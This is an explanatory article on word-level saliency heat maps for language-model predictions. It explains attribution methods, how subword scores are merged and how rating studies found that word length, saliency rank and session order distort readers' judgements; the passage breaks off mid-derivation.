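# How people read word-level saliency heat maps, and how word length and other surface features distort the reading

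## What a word-level heat map shows, and what it means to misread one

A word-level saliency heat map colours the background of each word in a text, with a stronger colour for words that had more influence on a machine-learning model's output. Developers use such maps to find out why a model classified a customer review as positive, or which line of a long instruction shaped a chatbot's answer. The colours are based on feature attribution, a family of methods that give each part of a model's input a number for its influence on the output.

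In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an early example of how these maps can be useful. They coloured the words of questions that a model had sorted by the type of answer required. The words "how many" stood out where the model predicted a numeric answer, as they should. In another question, the name "charles" stood out as a trigger for predicting a yes-or-no answer, a fault a developer would want to know about.

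Discoveries of this kind depend on a person drawing the right conclusion from the colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people often draw the wrong one. For instance, a word's length affects how important readers think it was to the model, even though the colour already shows its importance.

### From a review to a coloured review

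Suppose a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, and we give it the review "Great food, unpretentious service" (the review and all numbers in this example are made up). A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Suppose it leaves "great", "food" and "service" whole and cuts "unpretentious" into "un", "pretent" and "ious". The model then uses these tokens to compute a raw score of 1.3 for "positive".

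Attribution methods measure influence by comparing the model's output for a text with its output for a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no information. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions an empty string as a baseline for sentiment models. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing the numbers that represent each word inside the model with zeros. If the output is 1.3 for the text and 0.1 for the baseline, the difference of 1.2 is divided among the tokens.

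Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, usually in 20 to 300 small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one number in the input changes a little. It then multiplies the average gradient for that number by the difference between its real and baseline values. The result measures how much of the change in output came from that number.

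SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a SHAP score as the change in the model's expected output when one part of the input becomes known, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the parts. All but the shortest sentences have far too many orders to compute, so software usually estimates the average.

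Both methods are additive, meaning that the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $\phi_0$ is its output for the baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose that in the review "great" scores 0.4, "food" and "service" score 0.1 each, the three pieces of "unpretentious" score 0.2 each, and the comma scores 0. Adding these scores to the baseline output of 0.1 gives 1.3, which equals $f(x)$.

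### Merging the pieces into words

Few people want a separate colour for a word fragment such as "pretent", so Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) made whole words the default in *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models. Someone then has to decide how to combine the fragments' scores into one score for the word, a step that Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, call fundamental but often overlooked.

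A word's score is usually either the sum or the average of its pieces' scores. Three pieces scoring 0.2 each give 0.6 if summed and 0.2 if averaged. The table shows both results converted to the final scale, on which the highest-scoring word in the sentence gets 1.

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Sum, scaled | Average | Average, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
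| food | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| unpretentious | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| service | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

"Unpretentious" is the darkest word on the map when the scores are summed, but when they are averaged, "great" is the darkest and "unpretentious" drops to half strength. The model, its output and the attribution method are the same in both cases.

Papers and tools differ in how they combine the scores of a word's pieces into one score. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the pieces' SHAP values, so that the scores still add up to the output. *More Than Words* (2021), which splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", averages the pieces' scores before showing the text to people. Interpreto's documentation for *integrated gradients* lists the mean (the default), maximum, minimum, sum and signed maximum as options.

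For an additive method, summing the pieces' scores seems better than averaging them. The sum keeps the total at 1.2, while averaging loses a third of it and lowers a word's score merely because the tokenizer split it. Averaging also hides a strong score on a single piece, since pieces scoring 0.6, 0 and 0 would still average 0.2. According to *DePass* (2025), a high score on one piece can be a sign that it triggered the model's memory of the whole word.

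Summing causes a different problem when token scores cannot be negative, which depends on how an earlier step computes them. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and gradient methods score every number in the list. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways to combine these scores into one, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). For a list with just two scores, +0.3 and −0.3, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 0.42. Because an L2 norm is never negative, if the software then sums the norms over the pieces of a word, each extra piece can raise the word's score but never lower it.

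So merging alone can favour words that are split into many pieces. These aren't always the longest words, because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, even long ones, and to split rare ones. This effect is part of the score, so a reader who sees "unpretentious" in the darkest red and concludes that it had the highest score has read the map correctly, whether or not the merging rule is a good one.

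The effects of segment length and of summing over many tokens are easy to confuse. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that sums token scores over words, sentences or paragraphs. They warn that long segments will look more important than their scores imply, and that sums over many tokens may too. From a few case studies, they judged that this was not a major problem, because short segments such as punctuation did not get high scores and the important segments were still easy to spot. This suggests that people can still find the peaks in a map, but it doesn't settle whether a long and a short segment with the same score look equally important.

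Some methods score whole words from the start, so they need no merging. LIME, for instance, deletes parts of the text at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the open-source Learning Interpretability Tool, which displays such maps, notes that LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation, so each score is for a whole word.

### Scaling and colour

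A display needs numbers in a fixed range. The table above divides by the highest score in the sentence, so every sentence has a word in full colour, even if no word had much influence. The alternative is to use one divisor for a whole collection of texts, as Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) did in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They divided every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in their data, so a value of 0.2 became about 0.49. Colours can then be compared between sentences, but some sentences will be very pale.

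The designer of a heat map also has to decide how to show negative scores. A negative score means, roughly, that the model would be more confident in its prediction without the word. The Learning Interpretability Tool uses a two-hue scale for signed scores and shades of purple for unsigned ones. A single-hue map can't show the sign. From here on, "saliency score" means a word's score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more important.

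Schuff and colleagues turned this score into the saturation of a red background. A score of 0 gives white, 0.5 a medium pink and 1 pure red. They also set the text in a monospaced font, so the coloured area is proportional to the number of characters. At equal saturation, "unpretentious", with 13 letters, has 2.6 times as much red area as "great", with 5. Readers see this extra area even though it reflects the word's length and not its score.

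The reader's judgement is the last step in the chain that began with the model's output. Schuff and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important they thought a word was to the model. This rating is the word's perceived importance.

### Faithful, plausible, correctly read

An explanation of this kind can fail in several ways, and much of the research on heat maps concerns failures other than misreading.

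Faithfulness is how accurately the saliency scores describe what the model did, regardless of how readers interpret them. It is difficult to verify. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. They also caution that most scores are not causal effects, so a high score does not establish what would happen if someone changed the word.

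Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which two respectable methods, integrated gradients and the Shapley approach, give different results. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the real case, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the real case. The Shapley approach changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. It credits each input with half the rise, because the output rises only when the second input changes, and each input is second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

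*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and points out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. A map of the review with "great" and "unpretentious" in red looks right, but if the model relied on the comma, that map would mislead anyone who trusted it. The faithful map would have the comma in red, even though it would look silly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

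Reading a map correctly means taking from it what its colours encode. Suppose the comma did drive the prediction, the attribution method gave it 0.9, and the display shows it in strong red. A reader who rates its importance at 2, believing that punctuation can't matter, has misread the map even though every earlier step was sound. Schuff and colleagues introduce their study with a similar case and point out that people can misunderstand even entirely faithful scores. Better attribution methods will therefore not cure misreading. Someone may also read an unfaithful map correctly and so acquire a false belief about the model. A better display would not prevent this, because it does not make the scores more faithful.

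There is no settled term for misreading a heat map. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether an explanation helps users reach their goals). Plausibility, which she defines as an explanation appearing coherent and understandable, is the closest of the three to how people read a map. But a map can appear understandable to someone who is misreading it, and that person has little reason to check.

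### Misreading without a correct answer

A reader's rating of a word in a heat map can't be checked against a correct answer, the way a thermometer reading can be checked against the actual temperature. Suppose a reader rates a word shaded medium pink on a scale from 1 to 7. The middle of the scale is 4, but a reader who thinks of medium pink as "a bit important" and answers 3 has made no identifiable mistake. Schuff and colleagues describe this as a key difficulty, because they wanted to find what influences ratings without having an inherently correct perception to measure against.

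The way out is to compare ratings with one another. Jacovi and colleagues describe the ideal as ratings that the strength of the saliency explains entirely. In symbols, let $r$ be the rating, $s$ the saliency score, and $w$ everything else about the word and its surroundings, such as its length, its meaning or its place in the sentence. A reader is free of distortion if the expected rating depends on the score alone:

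$$E[r \mid s, w] = g(s)$$

The function $g$ may be steep or flat, may give high or low values overall, and may differ between readers. The only requirement is that $w$ makes no difference. Distortion is a systematic difference in perceived importance between words that have the same saliency score.

Suppose "food" and "unpretentious" each appear with a score of 0.5 in many different maps, and the same readers rate them 3.6 and 4.1 on average. Nobody can tell which average is right, if either is. But both words had the same colour, so if the difference persists over enough ratings, something other than the score must be causing it.

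This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of misreading. A reader who rates every word 4 shows no distortion but has learned nothing, so it is also worth checking that ratings rise with the score. The definition is also strict in one respect. If readers judge a word against the other colours in its sentence, they will rate the same score differently in different sentences. That counts as distortion, even though it isn't careless, especially when the software has scaled each sentence by its own highest-scoring word.

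The reader who gave the red comma a 2 is harder to interpret. They may not have registered the colour, or they may have seen it and suspected that the attribution method was wrong, which would be reasonable given how much the methods differ. Their rating of how important the comma was to the model would be the same in either case.

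## How rating experiments separate the effect of colour from the effect of the word

On an ordinary heat map, readers might rate "unpretentious" above "food" because the word is longer or because its colour is stronger. To separate these explanations, Schuff and colleagues gave words random colours, then fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of the colour and of the word's features together.

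### What participants saw and did

The experiment used 150 short sentences from online reviews in the English Web Treebank, a collection of texts with grammatical annotation for every word. Using reviews made it plausible that a model was classifying the sentences as positive or negative. Schuff and colleagues left out sentences that contain the same word twice, so a question about a word could refer to only one place in the sentence. They also left out sentences with words that the treebank splits into two tokens, such as "it's", and unusually long sentences, with a cut-off at 11 tokens.

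Each participant saw all 150 sentences as red heat maps and answered the same question about each: "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?" X was a random word or punctuation mark from the sentence. The scale ran from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"). Participants could also leave a comment.

Schuff and colleagues asked about only one word per sentence so that a participant's answer for one word could not influence their answers for the others. This also left time for more sentences.

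The experiment used a monospaced font because in most other fonts "little" is much narrower than "common", so two six-letter words would have different amounts of red. But in a monospaced font, longer words always have a larger coloured area. If they get higher ratings, the cause could be the extra red or something else about reading a longer word.

Every participant saw the sentences in a different random order. With a fixed order, ratings could have drifted during the session just because the later sentences were different. Schuff and colleagues left out a practice round because they wanted to see whether ratings change with experience. If early judgements differ from later ones, an audit of a model that relies on heat maps should include enough examples for the judgements to settle.

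Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They placed three trap sentences at random points in the last two thirds of the session to catch anyone who clicked through without reading or lost concentration. They replaced one person who failed all three, and everyone else passed.

Fifty people each rated 150 words, which gave 7,500 ratings. Schuff and colleagues removed 8 ratings of words with 20 or more characters and 50 ratings that took a minute or longer, leaving 7,442 for the analysis.

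### Why the colours were random

In this experiment, each word's colour showed a random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, instead of a score from a model or attribution method. Each participant got a new draw, so one might see "great" in deep red and the full stop in white, and another might see the opposite.

When a heat map shows a model's real saliency scores, a word's colour tends to be correlated with its other features. A sentiment model, for example, will usually give "great" a higher score, and so a darker colour, than "the". If participants rate emotional words highly, they may be responding to the colour or to their own sense of what matters in a review. Separating the two statistically requires enough pale emotional words and dark neutral ones, and real heat maps may contain few of either.

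Random scores provide plenty of both. They also allow a simple test. As before, let $r$ be the rating, $s$ the saliency score and $g$ the function that turns scores into expected ratings for a reader without distortion. Let $\ell$ be the length of the word. Because the scores are random, long and short words have the same mix of colours. If ratings depended on the score alone, the average rating for words of a given length would be

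$$E[r \mid \ell] = E[g(s) \mid \ell] = E[g(s)]$$

This number is the same for every word length, so if long and short words differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is a distortion.

Randomising the colours does not, however, separate the effects of a word's other features from one another. Schuff and colleagues could randomise the colour of "unpretentious" but not its length, and long words also tend to be rarer than short ones and to carry more meaning than "of" or "the". Attributing an effect to length therefore depends on using a statistical model that includes the other relevant features.

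Saliency rank is a word's place among the scores in its sentence, divided by the sentence's length. Because rank is computed from the scores, the two are correlated even when the scores are random. A word with a score of 0.95, for example, will be at or near the top of almost any sentence. Separating their effects therefore also depends on the statistical model.

The new draw for each participant spread the ratings over thousands of maps. This suited the aim of describing a general pattern rather than measuring the average rating of any particular map. But because no two participants rated the same map, the data cannot show how closely people agree about a given map.

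Random maps also look odd, since "the" is deep red as often as "excellent". Schuff and colleagues defend this by arguing that a saliency score should reflect the model's reasoning, which may not make sense. That is a fair point about faithful maps, but participants who see 150 such maps in a row might learn to ignore their own expectations or to distrust the colours, which might not happen with more sensible maps. Schuff and colleagues later ran a study with integrated-gradients scores to see which effects would remain.

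### From linear regression to an ordinal GAMM

Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, or ordinal GAMM. It is a linear regression with several additions. A plain linear regression on the saliency score and word length would be

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 \ell + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the change in rating per unit of score, $\beta_2$ is the change per additional character, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If two words have the same score, their predicted ratings differ only by $\beta_2$ times the difference in their lengths, so $\beta_2$ measures how much word length distorts the rating.

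The full model has ten factors. Six describe the word: its length, its frequency in a large body of text, its position in the sentence, its capitalisation, its grammatical role and its sentiment polarity (how positive or negative it is according to a dictionary). The other four are the saliency score, the saliency rank, the length of the sentence and the display index, which is the sentence's place in the sequence of 150 that the participant saw.

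Schuff and colleagues chose these factors as possible causes of misreading. Longer words have a larger coloured area, for instance, and participants may judge an emotional word by their own opinion of it rather than by its importance to the model. They included word position because eye-tracking studies had found that people tend to look at the centre of natural scenes.

The effect of word length might rise up to a point and then level off, which a straight line can't show. An additive model replaces $\beta_1 s$ and $\beta_2 \ell$ with smooth curves, $f_1(s)$ and $f_2(\ell)$. The fitting procedure penalises bends, so a curve bends only where the data support it. A further penalty can flatten a curve completely, which in effect removes the factor from the model.

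**Interactions.** Word length may matter more for a deep red word than for a nearly white one, which has hardly any colour to enlarge. To allow for this, the model adds a term for each pair of numeric factors, such as $f_3(s, \ell)$. Eight of the ten factors are numeric, which makes 28 pairs.

**Differences between participants and between sentences.** Baayen and Divjak (2017), in *Ordinal GAMMs*, an introduction to the method that Schuff and colleagues recommend, note that some people tend to give high ratings while others are more cautious. The model therefore includes a constant for each participant. It also gives each participant a separate slope for the saliency score, because one person's ratings may go from 1 to 7 as the colour deepens while another's stay between 3 and 5. Each sentence also has its own constant and slope. In the fitted model, participants differed greatly in both,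 but there was no clear sign that sentences differed.

The model does not fit a separate slope for word length for each participant. If the effect of length varies between participants, the test for an average effect will somewhat underestimate the uncertainty.

Schuff and colleagues' model fits a curve for display index because a person's ratings at the start of a session may not be comparable with those at the end. *The Cave of Shadows* (Baayen, Vasishth and colleagues, 2015) introduces GAMMs as a way to account for the effects of learning, fatigue and changing attention on experimental data. Schuff and colleagues use the same display-index curve for everyone, so their model can capture a shared trend but not one person's loss of concentration around sentence 90.

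The ratings from 1 to 7 have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such ratings can be treated as ordinary numbers, according to Schuff's (2024) dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, which includes the same experiment. Baayen and Divjak point out that, on a scale from 1 to 5, an ordinary regression may predict values such as 0.5 or 5.1, and the analyst then has to decide which ratings these correspond to.

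An ordinal model assumes that each rating reflects a position on a continuous latent scale. Six thresholds divide this scale into seven intervals, one for each rating. The factors, interactions and individual differences described above add up to $\mu$, a word's expected position on the scale. Random variation $\varepsilon$ shifts each judgement to $\mu + \varepsilon$, and the participant gives the rating for the interval that contains this position.

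### From the latent scale back to ratings

The probability of giving the rating $k$ is the probability that the judgement falls between the two thresholds around $k$:

$$\Pr(r = k) = F(\alpha_k - \mu) - F(\alpha_{k-1} - \mu), \qquad F(x) = \frac{e^x}{1 + e^x}$$

The thresholds are $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_6$, with $\alpha_0 = -\infty$ and $\alpha_7 = \infty$ at the ends. $F(x)$ is the probability that the random variation is below $x$. The variation follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

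Schuff and colleagues fitted their model with the R package mgcv. In *Smoothing parameter and model selection for general smooth models*, Wood, Pya and Säfken (2015) set out the formula above and describe how they added it to the package. Wood's manual page, *ocat*, confirms that the latent variable is logistic in version 1.9-4, and RDocumentation's *ocat* gives the same description for the older version 1.8-8. The study used version 1.8-38, which lies between them.

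The software always sets the first threshold to −1. It has to fix one value because adding the same number to $\mu$ and to every threshold would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A latent value such as 5.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the thresholds.

For the English study, Schuff and colleagues report thresholds of −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. The intervals for the ratings 2 to 6 are 1.86 to 2.31 wide, so the steps between ratings are fairly even. An ordinary regression might have given similar results in the middle of the scale, but not at the ends, where ratings cannot go below 1 or above 7.

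Suppose that some feature moves a hypothetical word from 5.2 to 5.9 on the latent scale while its colour stays the same. A rating of 5 or more requires a judgement above the fourth threshold, 5.15. The probability of this is $1 - F(5.15 - 5.2) \approx 0.51$ at 5.2 and $1 - F(5.15 - 5.9) \approx 0.68$ at 5.9. The same calculation for each rating gives the following table.

| Rating | Word at 5.2 | Word at 5.9 |
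|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 5 | 38% | 45% |
| 6 | 11% | 20% |
| 7 | 2% | 3% |
| **5 or more** | **51%** | **68%** |
| **Expected rating** | **4.5** | **4.9** |

Before rounding, the expected ratings are 4.51 and 4.87, so the shift changes the expected rating by a little more than a third of a point. Most single ratings would not change, because the shift is 0.7 and the intervals are about 2 wide.

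The effect on the rating also depends on the word's starting value. Moving a word from 10 to 10.7, where most ratings are already 7, raises the expected rating only from 6.62 to 6.78. The odds are easier to compare, because a shift of 0.7 multiplies the odds of passing any threshold by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2, whatever the starting value.

This conversion is needed because a significance test does not show how large an effect is. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the factor had no effect, and with 7,442 ratings even a very small effect can be statistically significant. Schuff's dissertation therefore treats effect size separately from significance.

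The model also involves 38 tests: eight curves for single numeric factors, two categorical factors and 28 pairs. Even if none of these had any effect, we would expect about two tests to give p-values below the usual limit of 0.05. A p-value just under 0.05 is therefore weak evidence, but the number of tests can't easily explain one below 0.0001, which Schuff and colleagues report for word length.

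### What the ratings cannot show

The ratings are self-reports, and no statistical model can determine why someone gave a deep red comma a low rating. Participants also answer only one question per word, whereas researchers usually measure subjective impressions with a tested questionnaire, as Schuff's dissertation explains.

Participants also did not have to find a fault in a model or decide whether to trust a prediction, so no decision depended on their ratings. Schuff's dissertation mentions a more practical way to compare explanations, by how often users accept a model's wrong predictions. Such an experiment could show whether a distortion of a third of a point on a seven-point scale ever affects users' decisions. A developer looking for the word that misled a model might find it just as quickly with the distortion as without it.

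Each participant rated only one word per map, so it remains uncertain how a reader would rank the words on a map by importance. If "unpretentious" gets a slightly higher rating than "food" at the same score, someone who sees both words side by side might still notice that the shades match and call them equally important.

The participants were also lay people. Schuff and colleagues urge researchers to test other audiences before trusting a heat map for them. People who build language models, for example, may know that punctuation can affect a prediction and so be slower to dismiss a red comma. They are also likely to use heat maps on much longer texts. A reader can take in every colour at a glance in a sentence of at most about 11 tokens, but not in a prompt of several pages.

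## Which word and sentence features shift the ratings

Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings in the English experiment, as it should. But Schuff and colleagues also found statistically significant effects of word length, sentence length, saliency rank, display index and sentiment. When they repeated the experiment with other texts, another language and real saliency scores, word length had a significant effect every time, while the other effects were less consistent.

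### The English reviews

The table below lists the ten factors in the analysis of the English reviews. The F statistic compares an estimated effect with its uncertainty. Like a p-value, it does not measure the size of the effect. The effective degrees of freedom show how much a curve bends. They are about 1 for a straight line, higher for a more curved one, and close to 0 if the fitting procedure has flattened the curve completely.

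| Factor | F | p | Effective degrees of freedom | How ratings change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | 728.9 | < 0.0001 | 12.1 | Rise with the score, except close to 1 |
| Saliency rank | 4.4 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | Fall from the strongest colour in the sentence to the weakest |
| Word length | 4.2 | < 0.0001 | 2.5 | Rise up to about eight characters, then fall |
| Display index | 2.1 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | Rise throughout the session |
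| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | Fall as sentences get longer |
| Sentiment polarity | 1.6 | 0.0065 | 2.1 | Lowest for slightly positive words, higher towards both extremes |
| Capitalisation | 1.8 | 0.16 | – | No clear effect |
| Grammatical role | 1.2 | 0.24 | – | No clear effect |
| Word frequency | < 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0 | No clear effect |
| Word position | < 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.0 | No clear effect |

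**Colour.** Participants clearly understood that stronger red meant a more important word. The curve for the saliency score rises about 10 units on the latent scale, judging by the axis of the published plot. The six thresholds between the ratings span about the same distance, from −1 to 9.22, so colour alone can move a word from one end of the rating scale to the other. Under the ordinal model, a move from 0 to 10 on the latent scale raises the expected rating from 2.0 to 6.6.

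**Word length.** Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rise with length because longer words have a larger coloured area. But ratings start to fall after eight characters, while the area keeps growing, so area can't be the whole explanation. An eight-letter word like "friendly" therefore gains more than a 13-letter word like "unpretentious".

Schuff and colleagues also found that word length interacts significantly with the saliency score, the display index and word frequency. The interaction with frequency has an F of 6.6, which is the highest of all 28 interactions and higher than the F for length by itself. Frequency therefore matters in this experiment even though it has no clear effect of its own. It is hard to tell exactly how frequency changes the effect of length, because very long words are nearly always rare and there can't have been many ratings of long, common ones.

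Word length interacted with display index. The fall in ratings for long words got steeper until about the 55th sentence and then weakened. Schuff and colleagues think the weakening reflects the general rise in ratings during the session, but they have no explanation for the steepening.

**Saliency rank.** Participants tended to rate a word higher when it had the strongest colour in its sentence than when it had the weakest, even if its shade was the same. For example, a word with a score of 0.6 has the strongest colour if the other words score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the weakest if they score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people judge colours relative to one another and not against a fixed standard of pure white and pure red.

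**Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Part of this would follow from rank, because a given score is less likely to be the highest when there are more words. With random scores, the chance that a word scoring 0.7 has the strongest colour in a sentence of $n$ words is

$$0.7^{\,n-1}$$

This is 70% in a two-word sentence and about 4% in a ten-word sentence. But the statistical model already includes rank, so sentence length has an additional effect. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people avoid very high ratings when a sentence contains a wide range of colours and they have no clear example of the maximum.

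**Display index.** Ratings rose almost linearly over the 150 sentences, without levelling off. The same word in the same colour would therefore tend to get a higher rating near the end of the session than at the start. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants are cautious at first, to leave room on the scale for more extreme cases.

**Sentiment polarity.** Participants rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than neutral words with the same colour, as we would expect if they mixed in their own view of which words matter in a review. This effect has the weakest statistical support of the five. In 38 tests of factors that have no effect, we would expect an average of about 0.25 p-values as low as 0.0065, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect, but it can't be ruled out.

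### How large the effect of word length is

The size of the word-length effect can only be estimated from the plotted curve. The plot's vertical axis is marked from 5.2 to 6.0 on the latent scale, and the curve and its shaded uncertainty band fit roughly within that range. The difference between the shortest words and eight-character words is therefore unlikely to be much more than 0.8. Because the band takes up some of that range, a reasonable estimate is 0.5 to 0.7.

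This raises the expected rating of a word in the middle of the rating scale by about 0.3 or 0.4 points, as in the earlier example of a shift on the latent scale.

Another way to judge the size is to find the change in colour that would have the same effect. The colour curve rises by about 10 units as the score goes from 0 to 1. If it were a straight line, a shift of 0.7 would correspond to a difference of 0.07 in the score. An eight-letter word with a score of 0.50 would then look about as important as a very short word with a score of 0.57. This is only an average, because the real curve is steeper in some places and flatter in others.

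A difference of 0.07 could matter to someone comparing words with similar scores, because it might reverse their apparent order.

The plots for the other four effects have axes that cover about the same range as the one for word length (5.2 to 6.0 for display index, sentence length and saliency rank, and 5.4 to 6.2 for sentiment), so none of these effects can be much larger than that of length. But effects add up on the latent scale, so several small distortions can together shift a rating by more than a point. For example, if each of the five effects added 0.5 for an eight-letter, strongly emotional word with the strongest colour in a short sentence late in the session, the total of 2.5 would raise the expected rating from about 4.5 to 5.7. This combination won't occur often, and interactions could make the real total larger or smaller.

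### German sentences and a fact-checking model

Schuff and colleagues then ran the experiment in German to find out whether the effects depend on English or on sentiment classification. They took sentences from PUD, another collection of texts with grammatical annotation, again assigned the colours at random, and told participants that the model was checking facts. Twenty-five German-speaking participants, from a pool covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, gave 3,750 ratings.

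The score, word length, sentence length and display index all had significant effects again. In German, though, ratings rose with word length until about 15 characters and then levelled off, whereas in English they fell after eight. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to German words being longer on average and to German compounds, which join several words into one. If they are right, the length at which ratings stop rising depends on what readers are used to.

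The effect of display index also levelled off after about half of the sentences. Schuff and colleagues think the German participants got used to the scale sooner because their sentences were longer, so each one showed them more coloured words. They expect English ratings to level off too in a longer session.

The axis for German word length runs from 2.5 to 5.0, about three times the range of the English one. This doesn't mean the effect is three times as large, because the shaded band on these plots includes uncertainty about the overall average rating, and an average based on 25 people with very different rating habits is quite uncertain. The axes for the other German effects are similarly wide.

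Saliency rank had no significant effect in German (p = 0.70), but three factors did that had shown none in English:

- **Capitalisation.** A word with a capital first letter scored 0.41 higher on the latent scale than the same kind of word in lower case, with a standard error of 0.12. For words entirely in capitals the difference was 1.91, but with a standard error of 0.96, so the true value could be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 4.
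- **Grammatical role.** Expressions of time such as "today" scored 1.70 higher than punctuation and numbers scored 1.39 higher, which is nearly a whole rating interval in this study.
- **Word position.** The place of a word in its sentence had a significant effect (p = 0.0002), with a curve that bends.

German nouns always start with a capital letter, so the effect of a capital first letter may come less from its appearance than from people expecting nouns to matter when a model checks facts. The analysis includes grammatical role, but this doesn't separate nouns from other words, since pronouns can also be subjects.

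Schuff and colleagues report low ratings for words that head a clause describing a noun (1.22 below punctuation) and for indirect objects (0.48 below), but neither difference is statistically significant. The evidence is better for placeholder words, such as "es" in "es regnet" ("it is raining"), which scored 1.01 below punctuation (p = 0.03). With more than 30 grammatical roles and only 25 participants, some of these estimates must be based on very few ratings.

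The two experiments differed in language, task, sentence length and participant pool. The German results are therefore good evidence that the effects of word length, sentence length and display index are not limited to English reviews. But because so much changed at once, we can't tell from them why rank lost its effect or why capital letters gained one.

### Wikipedia sentences with random scores

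Jacovi and colleagues returned to English but kept the fact-checking task. To study the influence of neighbouring words, they wanted texts with many fixed phrases, such as "ice hockey", so they used 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Their analysis also tests most of the earlier factors again.

Of the 76 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the version with random colours, 64 passed the three required hidden attention checks.

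Word length again had a significant effect, with an F of 16.4. This value is not comparable to the one for the English reviews, which was about a quarter as large. Jacovi and colleagues had more ratings, and they left interactions between pairs of factors out of their model because including them made it unstable. They report tests for word length but no curve, so their results confirm that word length affects ratings on Wikipedia sentences, but not that ratings rise up to some number of characters and then fall.

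Display index and grammatical role were also significant (both p < 0.0001), and capitalisation was narrowly significant (p = 0.042). Sentence length and saliency rank were not significant.

Jacovi and colleagues dropped all ratings of the first or last word in a sentence, because they were studying the effect of neighbouring words and needed one on each side. This may help explain the result for capitalisation. The first word of an English sentence is capitalised whatever kind of word it is. With first words excluded, a capital mostly marks a name or an abbreviation, which people may well consider important for checking a fact.

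### Maps with real saliency scores

All the experiments so far used random colours, which may have led participants to distrust the maps and rely on how the words looked instead. If so, the distortions might disappear on maps people see in practice. Two studies that used real scores address this objection.

Schuff and colleagues drew another 150 sentences from the same pool of English reviews. They used integrated gradients, with 30 steps between the baseline and the real input, to compute saliency scores for a sentiment model. They recruited 60 people who had not taken part in the earlier experiment. Each person rated one word in each sentence, seeing 50 sentences as ordinary heat maps and the other 100 as either bar charts or displays with corrected colours. The ordinary heat maps therefore account for 3,000 of the 9,000 ratings.

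On these heat maps, word length again had a significant effect (F = 4.2, p < 0.0001), and so did saliency rank (p = 0.0002). Word frequency had a significant effect of its own for the first time (p < 0.0001). The effects of sentence length (p = 0.23) and sentiment (p = 0.063) were not significant, though sentiment was close.

Jacovi and colleagues ran the other study, with SHAP scores on their Wikipedia sentences. The scores came from bart-large-mnli, a language model they used as a fact checker. All 36 participants passed the attention checks. Word length, display index and grammatical role significantly affected the ratings (all p < 0.0001), as did saliency rank (p = 0.002).

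Word length distorted ratings on real maps from two attribution methods, so the objection fails for that feature. But real scores make the results harder to interpret, for three reasons.

#### Scores can depend on the word

Random scores make the average ratings of short and long words directly comparable. Real scores don't if the attribution method tends to give long words higher scores. In symbols, the average rating for words of length $\ell$, without any distortion, is

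$$E[r \mid \ell] = \int g(s)\, p(s \mid \ell)\, ds$$

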